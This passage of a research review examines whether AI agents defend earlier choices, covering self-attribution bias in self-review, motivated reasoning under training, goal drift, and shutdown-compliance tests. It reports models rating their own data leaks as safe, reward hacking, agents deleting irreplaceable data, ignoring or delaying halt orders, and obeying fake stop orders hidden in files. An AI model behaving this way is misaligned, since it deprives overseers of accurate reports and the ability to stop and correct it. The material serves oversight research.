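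### A sunk cost or a script?

After o4-mini chose where to invest $10 million and saw bad results, it moved most of its money elsewhere. It stayed with the failing project when a prompt described a person with strong reasons to do so. In this model, a sunk cost and responsibility for it were not enough to cause escalation, but a story that called for escalation probably was. This is uncertain because the story was not tested without those pressures. The conversations between peers may be an exception, but they are weak evidence because their figures are in doubt. In the fishing game, other models persisted too long without any such story, for reasons that may have nothing to do with defending a choice.

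Readers expect an executive who has staked his career, savings and reputation on a division to put more money into it, so o4-mini may simply have been continuing a familiar story.

A scripted role can still do damage, because companies routinely write roles for their agents. If the instructions in the records case told the agent that it had championed the new system for years and that its future depended on the migration, it might resist a rollback that it would otherwise accept. The company can fix resistance caused by the script by rewriting the instructions, but that won't be enough if training has given the model a tendency to defend its earlier choices.

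The test suggested earlier for the records case varies the amount already spent and who made the first choice. It could separate these explanations if it also varied the script. The executive's personal troubles would appear in only half of the trials, and his stock options would sometimes depend on the other division. If the model favored whichever division his options depended on, self-interest would explain the result. The researchers could then order the model to stop investing and see whether it obeyed, which none of these studies did.

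## How language models judge their own actions and rule-breaking

An overseer who suspects a mistake often starts by asking the agent about it. Some software already depends on a model's judgement of its own work. Coding agents review their own changes before anyone merges them, and some assistants decide for themselves whether an action is safe enough to carry out.

### Rating the same action in two places

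In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge their own actions. They asked ten models (their list has eleven) to rate the same action, usually from 0 to 10, in three setups. In the first, the user presented the action in a fresh conversation and asked for a rating. In the second, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user asked for a rating as a follow-up. In the third, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the action as safer or more correct in the second or third setup than in the first.

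In one coding task, a model wrote a patch, or set of code changes, for a real problem reported in a software project and rated the patch's correctness. The researchers then ran the project's tests to see whether the patch worked. They used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

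When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it ranked about 1% of pairs wrongly (a score of 0.99). That share rose to about 8% when the patch was in its previous turn (0.92) and 11% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply (0.89). Its ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the bias was largest for the patches an overseer most needs to be warned about.

In a second coding task, the researchers planted code comments that looked like notes from the project's maintainers and encouraged insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these comments, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

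The computer-use tasks involved actions such as sorting e-mail, following links and responding to pop-ups. One set had 200 fixed scenarios, half of them about phishing or other scam e-mails. In another, an assistant handling a company's e-mail learned that the company might replace it and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

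### What triggers the bias

Telling a model that it had written a code patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a fresh conversation. They told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote it. Each model's average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of 10 across these conditions. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated authorship did affect Gemma, but their prompts that attributed the work to another model also included a warning about that model's accuracy.

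The bias was strongest for text the model had produced itself. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own work. Results for essays the models had not written were weak and inconsistent. Khullar and colleagues describe leniency as the more common response, but seven of the ten models in their ranking by average shift were harsher towards an essay presented as their own, and only three were more lenient.

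This makes it harder to test whether agents defend their past choices. An experimenter can easily write a choice into an agent's record, but the agent may not treat it like one it had generated itself. Most of the models that Biyani and colleagues ordered to stop were reading another system's work. They disobeyed at low rates, but might have resisted more if the work had been their own.

Khullar and colleagues also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. Their tasks were short and simple, so the size of the bias in an agent that has worked for hours is unknown.

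### A motive, or a mistake that persists

The controls fit poorly with the explanation that the model is protecting its self-image, because a model with that motive should respond when someone tells it that it wrote the patch. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an abstract on the same bias, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. In the formal model of Eyster and colleagues, an agent with only one option has nothing to regret and therefore nothing to justify.

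The error that led a model to take an action may also affect its review of that action. A model that relied on a fake maintainer's note while writing a patch may rely on it again when asked whether the patch is safe.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that poor judgement explains most of a related bias, in which a model prefers its own answer to another model's. They took questions where the model's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival's, and replaced that answer with an equally bad one from a third model. On a reading test, one small Qwen model chose its own wrong answer with an average probability of 30% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 36.5%, which suggests it was bad at judging questions it couldn't answer, not that it favoured itself. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty on such questions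 accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant after accounting for it.

Khullar and colleagues used the same model and the same patch in both conditions, so generally poor judgement can't explain what they found. GPT-5 recognized most of its faulty patches in a fresh conversation, so something in the original conversation must have stopped it from using that ability.

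A reader of the forum version of *Self-Attribution Bias* suggested that the bias may come from the model seeing the same text twice, or from the steps that led up to that text. Researchers could test the first explanation by repeating a patch in a fresh conversation, and the second by including the steps that led to the patch but presenting them as someone else's. The results with other models' patches count against repetition as the whole explanation, since a repeated patch should get a better rating whoever wrote it.

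The model may also just be continuing the text in a typical way, since people who have just handed in work rarely go on to call it dangerous. A patch by another model might interrupt this pattern because it differs from what the first model would have written, although nobody has shown that this is the cause.

Training may also play a part, as it seems to in the self-correction blind spot. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 models. With a blind spot of that size, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in users' messages would correct only about 28% of those in its own replies. In five of the training datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correction phrases such as "wait" or "hold on". Further training on 5,306 examples of errors being corrected reduced the blind spot by 76%.

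Tsui's models overlooked errors that the experimenter had written because they did not start checking. The models tested by Khullar and colleagues did check, but they judged text too favourably, mainly when they had actually produced it themselves.

All of these explanations could hold even if the model has no wish to have been right. An agent with the same bias could still excuse a bad migration and falsely reassure its overseer. What the overseer should do about it depends on which explanation is correct. If the conversation itself causes the bias, she can ask the question outside that conversation.

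### Review in a fresh conversation

Khullar and colleagues recommend this remedy for the failures they found. In the records case, the company could give the migration log and the agent's report to a new copy of the model, without the conversation that produced them, and ask it what is wrong.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), a small single-author study, tested how much this helps. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors the review found, and F1 combines the two.

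| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Fresh conversation, with the original instructions | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the original conversation, although the two also differed in the language of the review. It was not clearly better than a single review in the original conversation. The study's first version claimed it was, but Song later withdrew the claim and excluded one set of results. In that set, 92% of the reviewers' comments appeared word for word in the script that saved the results, so Song could not confirm that the model had written them.

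Song may have underestimated the benefit of a fresh conversation. Song planted the errors, so the model was reviewing mistakes it had not made, and Khullar and colleagues found the least bias for such mistakes. But Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh conversation removes the influence of the old one but doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

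Even the best reviewer in Song's experiment missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors. Errors about whether the work suited its intended setting were the hardest to find. The fresh reviewer caught 13% of these and the first review in the original conversation caught 18%, though Song did not test whether the difference was due to chance. The duplicates problem is an error of this type, since a migration log can look perfect to a reviewer who doesn't know why the company wanted the new system. The head of operations should therefore tell the new reviewer what the project was for, but leave out the first agent's arguments for continuing.

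### Arguing against an instruction

Some models admit that a kind of behaviour is wrong but still engage in it. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, found models that exploited bugs in its scoring code to get high scores without solving the tasks, which is known as reward hacking. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the models showed awareness that this was not what users wanted, and rejected cheating when asked about it. An overseer would therefore learn little about what such a model would do by asking it about its principles.

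A model that reasons in writing before it acts can use that reasoning to argue that a rule doesn't apply. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for starting from a conclusion one wants and looking for reasons to support it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) studied how motivated reasoning develops when a model's training conflicts with its instructions.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, in five separate settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for consistently preferring the risky option, the safe option, an immediate payoff or a later, larger one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst. After each round, they tested it with a list of principles that called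 for the opposite behaviour.

As training went on, the model followed the principles less often, and it increasingly argued that its answer was consistent with them. For example, a model trained to prefer immediate payoffs read a principle about being helpful as a reason to take the money now, and dismissed the larger, later payment because it might not need the money in a year. The same thing happened when the researchers trained for caution and the principles called for risk, so the pattern isn't limited to harmful behaviour.

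A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. One of the researchers separately rated 50 examples from one setting and gave the same score in 27 cases and a score within one point in 46. That is good agreement for such a vague quality, but the evidence has weaknesses. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and tested each model on about 60 examples. In all but the harmful-request setting, their main prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before it considered the principles, which encourages it to defend that answer. When they simply told the model to follow the principles, it complied more often, but in most settings compliance still fell during training.

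Motivated reasoning can be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Howe and Carroll distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written steps don't reflect the real process. An overseer could read everything the model considered and still be misled, because the reasoning was biased. The small model they used as a monitor sometimes approved an answer after reading the reasoning, even though it had correctly flagged the same answer when it saw only the answer. The larger model made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases. In the records case, the head of operations could protect herself by looking at what the agent did before reading its explanation.

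The model's reasoning differs from ex post rationalization as Eyster and colleagues define it, because the model had no past mistake to excuse and wrote its reasons before giving its answer. Its conclusion came from its training, while Bob's came from his own earlier purchase. But in both cases, the vaguer the rule or value, the easier it is to find a reading that permits the conclusion.

### Reinterpreting a rule learned in training

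In Howe and Carroll's experiment, the principles were only in the prompt. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked what happens when a model has learned its rules through training. They taught gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The last two are easy to measure because the original model did not have those preferences. The training used documents describing the rules, examples of reasoning that applied them, and reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded helpful answers that broke none of the rules.

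The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rule against harm when a harmful request arrived in a particular disguised form, and penalized harmful answers to plainly worded requests. The table shows how often the models gave a seriously harmful answer to disguised requests not used in training.

| Model | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
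| Models that had learned the rules | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |

The rules slowed the change but didn't prevent it. A model that had learned the other four rules but not the one against harm changed about as slowly, reaching 59% after 60 steps. The rule against harm therefore seems to have added little.

The models did differ in how they reasoned. In 92% of the harmful answers from models that had learned the rules, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply. One model, for instance, described a weapon as small. The figure for the original model was 34%, and it often gave no justification. Part of this gap is because the models with rules considered them more often. In about 86% of their harmful answers, they described the request as harmful or considered whether to answer it, compared with 24% for the original model. But even among those answers, the models with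 rules interpreted a rule as too narrow to cover the request about 72% of the time, compared with 25% for the original model.

Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the models retain their rules but engage in motivated reasoning. Reward alone could produce this pattern, without any tendency to try to look consistent. The models had learned to consult their rules before answering, and the later reward depended only on the final answer. A model that begins its reasoning with a rule against harm can reach a rewarded answer only by finding an exception, so training would strengthen whatever exceptions it found.

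The researchers suggest that training that works against a model's rules may have contributed to some recent incidents. In one, a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. Their experiment makes this plausible, but it used a single fairly small model, deliberately rewarded the bad behaviour, and included only one training run for each set of rules.

### Instructions and retraining

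An instruction is the easiest form of correction, and both experiments show its limits. After 60 steps of the training described above, Khursheed and colleagues added the full rules to the models' instructions. This reduced harmful answers in all 12 training runs, but most of the effect of the training remained. They also compared starting the model's reasoning with a sentence about checking its rules and starting it with one about restating the problem. Of 3,458 requests, the model refused 524 only after the sentence about rules and 153 only after the other sentence. The net gain of about 11 percentage points in refusals is useful but far too small to restore the original behaviour.

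Suppose the developer trained the records agent by rewarding finished migrations, and the company then added a written rule that the agent must stop when told. The agent might decide that the head of operations had only asked for a pause, or that copying the last few records is part of stopping. The company could leave less room for these interpretations by naming the exact action it wants, such as shutting down the copying program immediately. Training that rewarded stopping would address the cause more directly.

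Retraining changed behaviour much more than reminders did. The models that learned to break the rule against harm had almost always refused such requests before, but about 120 training steps were enough to reverse this. Their old rules did not preserve the old behaviour, and their reasoning changed to fit the new one. This suggests that a developer can retrain a model without first persuading it. However, the models had no way to detect, refuse or sabotage the training, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do if it could.

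The effects of retraining also depended on the setting. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models that had learned the rules also learned to cheat. The researchers tried to prevent this by devoting about a quarter of the training to questions about the rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations, and rewarding good answers, but the models cheated just as much on the coding tasks. On short written tasks unlike the coding environments, however, the models that had learned the rules cheated only about half as often as the original model did after the same training.

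A developer who wants an agent to abandon failing migrations should therefore train it on some failing migrations and test it on others. An agent that has only learned to answer questions about when to stop a migration may explain the rule correctly but still keep copying records during a failing one.

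## Agents in long tasks: recovering from errors, changing goals and stopping

An agent partway through a long task decides what to do next by reading a record that includes its earlier mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces what follows such mistakes in 2,518 recorded runs. The agents were repairing software, operating a computer through a text terminal or analysing biological data. Human annotators marked the step where each run first went wrong.

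The annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at the time, so a reasonable choice that turned out badly would not count as an error. To count as wrong, a step also had to change something and lead away from every path that could still solve the task. For the first two kinds of work, the researchers compared the steps that followed correct steps with those that followed wrong ones.

| | Software repair | Computer use |
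|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

### Why errors cluster

An agent that kept building on its first mistake to vindicate it would produce figures like these, but they can also arise when no step influences the next. Suppose 94% of tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of error at each step, and 6% are hard, with a 50% chance. The next step is then wrong about 2.5% of the time after a correct step and about 38% of the time after a wrong one, only because a wrong step is a sign that the task is hard.

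Some errors cause others. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed will write several commands that depend on it. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the mistakes into fresh faults and consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This fits their view that errors spread, but an error can spread through a corrupted file or a false belief even if the agent doesn't resist correction.

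Many agents also didn't notice their mistakes. Only 30.5% of runs with a mistake went on to solve the task, and in 38.5% the agent's later reasoning never acknowledged a problem. When the mistake caused no visible failure, agents caught it in about one run in seven. On Eyster and colleagues' account, agents that didn't notice a mistake had no need to justify their earlier choices.

The runs in which agents did notice their mistakes are more relevant. Computer-use agents usually recognized their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, while software agents overlooked 76% of theirs and still solved 72% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, since tests in software repair expose errors and confirm fixes even if the agent's own reasoning missed the problem. They describe the findings on recovery and detection as directional because the samples were smaller than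 for their main results.

An agent that recognizes a mistake and carries on may be rationalizing, or it may not know how to repair the damage. The records migration is more like computer use than software repair because nothing visibly fails when duplicates remain. The company could give the agent the missing feedback by running a program that counts duplicate customers after every batch.

Feedback can also come too late to undo the harm, even if the agent accepts it. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Across all the runs, the researchers found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of which were irreversible.

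### Getting stuck with no past to defend

Agents can fail to recover simply because they plan badly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, describe an agent that reasons one step at a time and always takes the action that looks best immediately:

$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s)=\arg\max_{a}\ \hat r\big(s,a,T(s,a)\big)$$

Here s is the current situation, a is an available action, T(s, a) is the situation that action leads to, and r̂ is the immediate score. The formula has no term for how the agent reached s or who chose the earlier steps, so an agent that follows it cannot be acting to justify its past.

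A greedy agent, which chooses the action with the highest immediate score, can still look stubborn. Suppose copying another batch of records scores 1, while starting a rollback scores −5 now and leads to a step worth 15. The greedy agent keeps copying. An agent that looks one step further rolls back, because two steps of copying total 2 and the rollback totals 10.

The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on questions that required following a chain of links through a database of facts. After an early error, the greedy version rarely recovered, and keeping several candidate paths open helped little. A version that simulated what would follow from each action recovered much more often. When the researchers forced a correct first action, all versions did about equally well, and when they forced a misleading one, all versions failed. Looking ahead therefore helps an agent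 avoid a bad commitment more reliably than it helps it escape one. Current models that reason at length before acting may look ahead to some extent without special software.

Forgetting is another possible cause. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on tasks that they made progressively longer. As the tasks grew, planning errors and memory lapses, such as losing track of a constraint, made up a larger share of the failures. In one example, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before the transfer is complete. An agent that did this in the records case would make rollback impossible simply by doing the steps in the wrong order.

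The study sorts failures into seven categories, none of which is for defending an earlier choice. A run in which an agent did defend one would have been classified under planning errors or false assumptions. The study therefore shows that ordinary causes of failure are common in long tasks, but it could not have detected self-justification.

### Evidence the agents had and did not use

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined what information in the record of a failing run could have stopped it. In their example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

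They then examined 95 failed runs, nearly all by systems in which several agents work together. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. In one of those 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

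The 19 runs are the ones that most resemble self-justification. But the agent that acknowledged the evidence may not have been the one that made the mistake, and careless checking would look the same. To tell self-justification from carelessness, researchers would have to give the same evidence to an agent that had made the error and to one that had not.

An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the same loop returned in another form. No response fully removed the error, but the researchers studied only failed runs, and a run in which the agent fully removed its error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

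They also judged which safeguards would have detected the error and could have acted on it. More than one safeguard could apply to the same run.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rule for ending runs that have stalled | 40% |
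| Record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the records case, cutting the agent's context back to before it chose the vendor would leave it no past choice to defend. But the agent would probably choose the same vendor again unless somebody also told it about the duplicates.

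These percentages come from a language model's judgements about what might have helped, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The same model did all the annotation. On the runs that also had human labels, it placed the start of the error within one step of the human label 59% of the time.

### Selling what an earlier goal bought

The existing experiments closest to testing correction after a commitment use a simulated investment firm. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had a language model manage a portfolio with the overall goal of keeping carbon emissions low. They instructed it at the start to pursue profit until the firm reached a certain size, then return to the emissions goal. They also explicitly instructed it to sell the stocks with comparatively high emissions in this second phase. When that phase began, more than 95% of the portfolio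 was in profitable, high-emission stocks.

The researchers measured two kinds of failure over the next ten simulated quarters. An agent drifts through action if it keeps spending new money in ways that don't serve the emissions goal. It drifts through inaction if it fails to sell what it bought earlier. They score inaction by comparing the agent with a baseline agent that started with no holdings and pursued low emissions throughout:

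$$GD_{\text{inaction}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\beta_e}{\Omega_e}-\frac{\beta_b}{\Omega_b}\right)$$

β is the value of the high-emission stocks at the end of a run and Ω is the value of the whole portfolio. The subscript e marks the agent under test and b marks the baseline. If the tested agent ends with 60% of its portfolio in high-emission stocks and the baseline agent with 5%, the score is 0.55.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. In the second phase, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but it left more of its old ones unsold the longer the first phase had been. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly through inaction, even after a first phase of 64 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. All these models date from 2024.

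An overseer who looked only at Haiku's new decisions would conclude that it had accepted the change of goal. The equivalent in the records case would be an agent that starts no new migrations but leaves the failed one in place.

This still differs from a sunk cost, because the agent can recover the money by selling its shares at the market price. The agent also has no mistake to justify, since its instructions called for the purchases. It had the order to change course from the beginning and had to recognize for itself when that order applied, so an agent that leaves its shares unsold may not be resisting anyone. Arike and colleagues compare leaving shares unsold to people's tendency to treat failing to act as less serious than acting wrongly.

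Drift did increase with the length of the first phase, as it would if agents became attached to what they had built up. However, a longer first phase also gives the agent more examples of its own profit-seeking to imitate. The researchers tried to separate the possible causes by altering the record:

- They replaced the first phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift fell sharply for almost every model, so the sheer distance from the opening instructions was not the main cause.
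- They replaced everything the agent had said and done in the first phase with random strings but kept the messages it had received. Drift increased with the number of these nonsense replies.

An agent has no reason to defend a random string, so the second result suggests that agents imitate whatever pattern is in the record. The evidence is only suggestive. The models that drifted most in this version also tended to drift most in the original experiment, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

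The researchers also had two models continue each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own work. Sonnet made no misaligned purchases when continuing its own work, but it made some after taking over from GPT-4o mini. If models drifted mainly because they were attached to their own choices, both should have drifted less when continuing the other's record. Again, most of the differences were not significant, but their direction suggests that the quality of the earlier work matters more than which model did it.

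### Newer models and inherited portfolios

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with models from 2025. The models mostly resisted pressure to abandon a goal they had held from the start, but many did worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from the goal.

In one version, GPT-4o mini bought low-emission stocks for 32 quarters and then should have switched to pursuing profit. Ten quarters after the switch, a newer model took over. Most of the newer models recognized the right goal and put all new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

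So models leave purchases in place even when another model made them. The same failure in the earlier experiment is therefore weaker evidence that models are loyal to their own choices. Loyalty could still explain it, because the new model may have treated the purchases as its own. The result also suggests that handing a failing project to a fresh agent may not fully solve the problem. If the company passes on the full record, the new agent may stop the copying but leave the half-finished database running.

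Clearer instructions sometimes helped. In a related test, GPT-5-mini had trouble following the goal perfectly until the researchers stated that the budget included stocks the model already held, after which it did so consistently. Some apparent reluctance to undo earlier work may therefore be uncertainty about whether undoing it is part of the job. For example, "stop the migration" is less clear about this than "stop the migration and return every record to the old database".

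The same researchers suspected that models would be less likely to change course when they had taken the earlier actions themselves. They had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed its opening instructions to require low emissions and let it continue without announcing the change. GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

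Menon and colleagues could not tell whether the models that kept going had missed the new instructions or had noticed and ignored them. They also did not run this test with another model's 15 quarters in the record, so the results can't show whether switching was harder because the model had made the earlier choices itself. The model was given a new goal, but nobody told it that its earlier choices were wrong.

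Another of their tests shows how much the placement of an instruction matters. They kept the opening instructions, which favoured profit, and added a user message asking for low emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning followed the emissions goal, as did the Gemini models, while the GPT models kept to the opening instructions every time. The models had no long history to overcome in this test, so the comparison is loose. Still, a company that wants to redirect Sonnet would probably do better to send it a message than to edit its instructions silently, and the reverse may be true for the GPT models.

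In a second simulation, agents had to rank emergency patients by insurance status while hospital staff urged them to rank by medical need. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered fully. The researchers think this was because the task was simpler and mostly required sorting a list. Following the instructions also meant putting insured patients ahead of sicker ones, so an overseer might not want agents to stick perfectly to the assigned goal.

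### Orders to stop partway through

In all of these simulations, the agents could continue working towards some goal, whereas an order to stop leaves them with unfinished work. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a written standard for such orders. Under this standard, an agent told to halt must issue no further commands and must not treat an incomplete task as a reason to continue. It may take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, and should then report what it has done and why it stopped.

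To test whether models follow such an order, Munirathinam asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to check the health of a server, which usually took about four commands. After the first or second command, a halt notice appeared in the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the output. When it was a separate message, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs, but only after finishing the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs in the same set-up.

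The same two GPT models had been much more likely to stay away from a server that displayed a notice forbidding automated access. GPT-4o mini withdrew every time and GPT-4o more than half the time. The agents may have been less likely to stop after starting because they had become committed, but the two notices also differed in wording and placement, and the second task had more steps. A sunk cost is an unlikely explanation, because the agents had invested at most two short commands.

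Arguably, not every ignored halt is a failure. Text in a command's output could come from anyone who can write to the server, and an agent that obeyed it would be easy to sabotage. In the shutdown tests described earlier, Biyani and colleagues treat such text as unauthorized and count stopping as a failure. They first sent genuine orders as unsigned plain text, and later gave agents a way to check a cryptographic signature on each one. In separate runs without signatures, they hid fake stop orders in files and query results. The table shows the results on one set of terminal tasks.

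| Model | Did not comply, signed order | Did not comply, unsigned order | Obeyed a hidden fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

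Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed unsigned orders to stop most readily, but they were also among the easiest to stop with a fake order. Fable 5 obeyed every signed order and ignored nearly all the fake ones, but it also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine unsigned orders. A large part of what looks like resistance to shutdown may therefore be doubt about who sent the order, and a company can remove much of that doubt by giving the agent a way to check.

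Agents sometimes resist an order even after verifying that it is authorized. In the sessions recorded from real developers' work, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the signature. Kimi K3 verified one order for a scheduled shutdown and still asked for a delay, because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In the version without signatures, the agent neither stopped nor declared a refusal or delay in 77% of non-compliant responses, so someone watching only for open refusals would have missed most of them.

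### Effort already spent or work left to do

Neither shutdown study varied how much work an agent had already done while keeping the remaining work the same. The closest comparison comes from Biyani and colleagues, who inserted the shutdown order at different points in the record. On one set of programming tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% when the order came near the start to 1.2% when it came near the end. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Agents also claimed more often towards the end that they were nearly finished.

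Agents defending their past effort would produce this pattern, but so would agents that cared only about the small amount of work left. On the terminal tasks, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Most of the fall in Qwen's rate on these tasks came from fewer responses calling the order suspicious. Position in the record affects trust as well as commitment, so a rising or falling rate can't isolate the effect of either.

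The wording of the orders provides a better clue. Five of the six contained no judgment of the work, but in the sixth the agent learned that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not merge its changes. An agent attached to its past effort should resist this order most, since it means the effort was wasted. But when signatures were available, non-compliance was lowest under this order in all three settings.

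This suggests that agents in these tests continued mainly because they thought finishing was still useful, and stopped when they learned that it wasn't. The evidence is indirect, because the cancellation both removes the reason to finish and makes the past work worthless. An agent with a strong wish to have been right could still stop because finishing had no benefit. The order also didn't say that the agent had done anything wrong, and a team can cancel good work. The head of operations can still easily try this by telling the agent, along with the order to stop copying, that the company won't use the new database.

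If she can't rely on the agent's cooperation, she can have another program stop it. Munirathinam had the harness end the run as soon as a halt notice appeared. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, compared with 23% when the model decided whether to obey the same notice. The method works whatever the agent's reasons for continuing, but it only stops the copying, and somebody still has to put the records back.
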